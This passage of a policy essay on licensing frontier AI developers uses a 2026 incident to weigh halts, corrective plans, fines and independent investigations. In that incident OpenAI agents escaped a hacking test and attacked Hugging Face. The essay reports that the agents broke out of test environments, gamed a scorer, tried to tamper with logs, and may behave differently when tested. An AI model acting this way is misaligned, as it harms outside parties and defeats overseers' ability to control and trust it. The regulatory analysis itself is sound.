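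Those evaluators need protection from commercial pressure. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator would still know that it might lose next year's contract if its report was strict. An authority could remove that pressure by choosing the evaluator itself, as the US Commerce Department chose ZTE's compliance coordinators.

### The Hugging Face break-in, if OpenAI had held a licence

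In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face. A licence could have required OpenAI to report every escape from a test environment, just as select agent laboratories have to report every release.

The authority could first have acted well before July. OpenAI found that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. One report of an escape would have justified at least briefly halting that environment, and several would have justified halting the whole class. But a duty to report covers only the signs a developer notices, so the authority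 would also have needed inspectors who read the logs themselves to find the others.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the authority could have done |
|---|---|---|
| May to early July | Agents exploited flaws and left test environments | Halt the affected environment; require a corrective action plan |
| 16 to 21 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI identified and disclosed its own role | Halt all hacking tests, lock the unreleased model and preserve the logs |
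| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published reports | Make OpenAI's repair plan binding and decide whether to refer the case |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted its largest training run | Allow a restart only after outside tests, at first on a small scale for 30 days |
| 20 September | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Halt the run; withdraw permission for similar ones |

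The 30-day trial would still have been in force on 20 September, 23 days after the restart. It might not have prevented the new failure, but fewer agents would have been running when it happened.

Reasonable regulators would disagree about how much of OpenAI's work to suspend in July. One might halt only the hacking tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models had been operating with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the danger was mostly limited to the tests.

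A stricter regulator would point out that the agents had exploited shared infrastructure and compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research systems, so suspending work in only one environment would do little good. This regulator would stop all internal research in which agents could use outside tools until OpenAI showed that its environments were separate.

For the first few weeks the stricter approach seems better. OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). A company that discovers an attack this way cannot be confident that it knows where else its agents have been. But neither regulator would have had much reason to close OpenAI's public services, because that would have disrupted millions of people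 without making the internal tests safer.

Anthropic's proposed threshold would have made even the narrower halt difficult. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading developers have reported has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The draft's test concerns future risk, so the government could have argued that agents able to break into a major platform met it. OpenAI could have replied that harm on that scale was not imminent, and a judge would have had to decide between them before anyone fully understood the incident. The ladder's trigger, that an agent left its test environment, is much easier to prove.

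OpenAI's own plan of action could have become the corrective action plan. It covers network access, tighter confinement of agents, regular security testing, better alerts, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, changes to training, and a central process for responding to incidents. To enforce such a plan, the authority would need a date, a test and an outside checker for each item. To test the alerts, evaluators could replay the agents' behaviour from July, along with altered versions, and measure how much of it the alerts caught.

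Regulators would also disagree about referral. OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day of discovering it, and there is no public evidence that it lied. One regulator might therefore delay referral so that engineers would speak freely about what went wrong. Another would refer the case at once, because somebody had failed to act on warnings and an investigator could find out who knew about them.

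The outside investigation in August could not settle this. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to a copy of their statement in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The warnings came before those dates. Under a licence, the investigators would choose which dates to examine.

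METR, which supplied two of the three, has since urged developers to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* compared OpenAI's terms with the access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an American plane crash, and suggested going further by making investigations compulsory above a set severity. The board looks for causes and does not punish anyone. A similar body for AI could question engineers about a failure while another agency considered penalties.

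### Where the comparison with laboratories breaks down

An authority can order a laboratory to destroy its anthrax, but it can't recall a model's weights once a developer has published them, because anyone can keep a copy. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. The authority therefore has to make its decision before publication. Afterwards it can still refer a developer that broke the rules, but suspension does almost nothing about the copies.

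A leaked model can also make other companies' models more dangerous. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, people use a leaked model to develop attacks that defeat the filters on another company's better model. That company withdraws its model although it has done nothing wrong. To order such a withdrawal, an authority would need a power like that of the US health department, which can suspend a laboratory for public safety without finding a breach.

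Customers also depend on a released model constantly, whereas few people notice in the short term when a laboratory stops experiments. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before much had come to depend on them. Withdrawing an established model could disable thousands of other companies' products, some of them in hospitals or power grids.

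An authority could prepare for a withdrawal by making a tested substitute, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, a condition of the licence. Contracts should also exempt safety withdrawals from any promise of uninterrupted service. Without these preparations, a withdrawal would harm customers so much that officials might never order one, and developers would know that. Even with them, authorities should restrict a single capability or group of users much more often than they order a full withdrawal.

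The select agent programme supervises 230 laboratories, but an AI authority might have only a handful of licensees. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The authority could station inspectors at each company, but it would learn slowly because it would see few cases. Each halt would also affect a large part of the market and probably attract lobbying at the highest level, as ZTE's ban did. This is a reason to fix the most important triggers for a halt in advance, when nobody knows which company they will stop.

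A suspension can also send customers to a less careful rival. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, so that no single company bears the full cost of a withdrawal. An authority could help by testing other licensed models for the same flaw and applying the same limit to any that have it. It could not do this to developers abroad, so foreign competition is a reason to halt as little as safety allows and to seek agreements with other countries.

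Checking a repaired model is harder than checking a repaired air filter. Technicians can measure what passes through a filter, but a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Even if an AI agent never tries to escape in 300 independent tests, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident only that it would try in fewer than about 1 per cent of similar cases (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A developer running a million such agents a month could still see up to 10,000 attempts. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without an attempt.

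That calculation assumes that the agent acts the same way in tests as elsewhere. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents in July took less than four hours to find a cheat that worked throughout their test, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it. They also tried to tamper with logs. A restoration test should therefore put more weight on barriers outside the model, such as a network with no route to the internet, than on evidence that the model has improved. Work should also resume gradually, with close monitoring after the formal repair is complete.

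Finally, laboratory deadlines are too long for frontier AI. An American laboratory with an ordinary fault may have more than ten weeks from the end of an inspection to correct it. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with version 5.1 after twelve weeks, so a faulty model could be close to retirement by the time its repair was due. Automated systems can also fail within minutes. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour. The most urgent halts should therefore be automatic. A corrective action plan should also apply to the developer's methods and all its later models, because otherwise a new release would end the obligation.

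Developers update AI models quickly, so a licensing authority would have to decide when an update is substantial enough to require a new application. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) raise this question in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to let makers of medical devices describe some future updates in advance, so that one approval covers them. An AI licence could likewise cover small changes described in advance and require a new review when a model gains a dangerous ability or a new kind of access.

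### A fine of eleven days' revenue

The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover equals about eleven days of revenue. If an authority closed all of a company's services for more than eleven days, the lost sales would exceed that fine.

The table shows how long each halt would have to last for the lost sales to equal the fine. The shares of revenue are invented.

| What the authority halts | Share of revenue lost | Days until lost sales equal the fine |
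|---|---|---|
| All services | 100% | 11 |
| One popular model | 40% | 27 |
| One capability | 5% | 219 |
| One training run | 0% | Never |

A halt would reduce the company's costs as well as its revenue. If the company saved 40 cents for every dollar of sales it lost, a complete halt would take about 18 days to cost as much as the fine. The savings might be much smaller, since developers commit to paying for computers years ahead. Some customers would also never return.

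Halting a training run costs no immediate revenue but delays the next model. If that model would raise sales by 20 per cent, each day of delay postpones income worth a fifth of a day's revenue, and after 55 days the postponed income equals the maximum fine. The company can reduce other losses by using the idle computers to serve customers.

An authority could therefore order a short halt to training much more readily than the select agent programme can close a laboratory. During the halt, the developer can still pay its staff and serve its customers, and officials have time to find out what happened. Because the halt does the developer little harm, the developer has less reason to hide the next escape. But the halt would also be a weak punishment, so the authority would still need fines or prosecution for a company that had lied.

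Small fixed penalties have almost no effect on a large developer. The $1 million that California can seek for a violation is about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. An authority should also not let a developer pay to avoid a safety halt, because almost any large developer would choose to pay.

### The case for a licence, and the case against it

A licence makes most sense when nobody could pay for the harm afterwards. The opinion article in Common Dreams notes that insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only when money can repair the damage. They can help after a chemical plant explodes, but not after a catastrophe that kills much of the population. If such a disaster is a serious possibility, a government has to check the work beforehand.

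*Frontier AI Regulation* gives another reason to license development as well as release: thieves could steal a model, or staff could leak it, before the company sells it. The Hugging Face break-in is an even stronger example, because the model mainly responsible was for internal research only, so a licence for release alone would not have covered it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an American licensing system could survive a constitutional challenge, and compares it with the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants. Before they began to develop a model, developers would have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that the model will be safe enough to release.

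Guha and colleagues raise the main practical objection, which is that it is hard to write a standard that a model must meet before release. A regulator can crash-test a car because it knows what people do with cars, but a general-purpose model has no single task. The authority would also need enough experts to approve and revoke licences and watch for breaches, and the US government already struggles to hire them. Even the FDA, with its long experience, took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard drug application in 2018, which is long enough for Anthropic to release three new versions of Fable.

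Carpenter and Ezell (2024) raise similar doubts in *An FDA for AI?*, questioning whether officials could define the product they were approving and pointing out that the possible harms are deeply uncertain. No experiment can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe the way a drug trial can count side effects.

Much of the enforcement ladder avoids these problems, because an inspector can establish that an agent escaped or that a company missed a deadline without predicting every use of a model. The objections still apply fully to approval before training and before release. A government could start with the enforcement powers and add advance approval when evaluators have better tests.

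Guha and colleagues also suggest that controlling laboratories and their suppliers may be more effective than regulating AI. They found much the same pointers towards making a pandemic on Wikipedia as chatbots had given students in a 2023 experiment. However, the models in that comparison are now very old. The break-ins of 2026 also show a danger from developers' own systems that no rule for biology laboratories would reduce.

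Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argue that malicious developers would ignore the law. Governments could monitor data centres, but they would have to monitor more and more of them as training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $23 million seven years later. They conclude that licensing would provide a few years' delay at most.

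A delay of a few years could still be valuable if people used it to repair vulnerable software or prepare for epidemics. The leading developers also spend far more now than in 2023, so only a few companies have the newest models, and an authority can find them. But a model that can help design a pathogen does not become safer when a better one appears. If the danger lies in a fixed level of ability, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that a licence can only delay the spread of that ability. The authority can keep raising its threshold if the danger lies mainly in the newest and least understood models.

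The other major worry is that licensing could concentrate the market. Large companies can afford lawyers and tests that a start-up cannot, so a licence may protect them from competition. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when thousands of applications depend on one model, they all share its security flaws. Concentration would also weaken enforcement, because a regulator will hesitate to suspend one of only two or three suppliers.

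A high threshold would exempt small companies, and firms that spend $1 billion a year on research can afford an inspection. However, Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a company's size is an unreliable guide to how dangerous its models are. The two complaints are also in some tension, because a licence that anyone can evade can hardly protect big companies from all competition. Both could still be partly true if honest start-ups gave up while criminals carried on.

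Licensed companies might also come to control their regulator. Guha and colleagues cite research that links lobbying by doctors to the spread of licensing in health care. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an agency that could grant and revoke licences, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Anthropic's draft AI bill would restrict the government's power to stop Anthropic, and observers consider its thresholds high, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Companies may make such proposals sincerely and still benefit from them. If the regulator published every halt and restart, with reasons, favouritism would be easier to see, but the companies would still have more expertise than the regulator.

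A licensing agency would also take months or years to set up, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary system for sharing models with federal evaluators and expressly states that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, according to a Hoover Institution paper. Congress would probably have to act before the government could require licences.

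Congress could create much of the enforcement ladder without requiring a licence. British inspectors can ban dangerous work or order repairs in workplaces that need no licence. The Senate draft that Stan described would combine a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models. According to The News International, the House FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

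A licence would add a check before work begins, conditions that the authority can tighten for one company, and the threat of revocation. Suspending the licence after a failure would also make the developer wait for officials to agree before restarting, whereas under a power to issue orders it can restart unless they forbid it in time.
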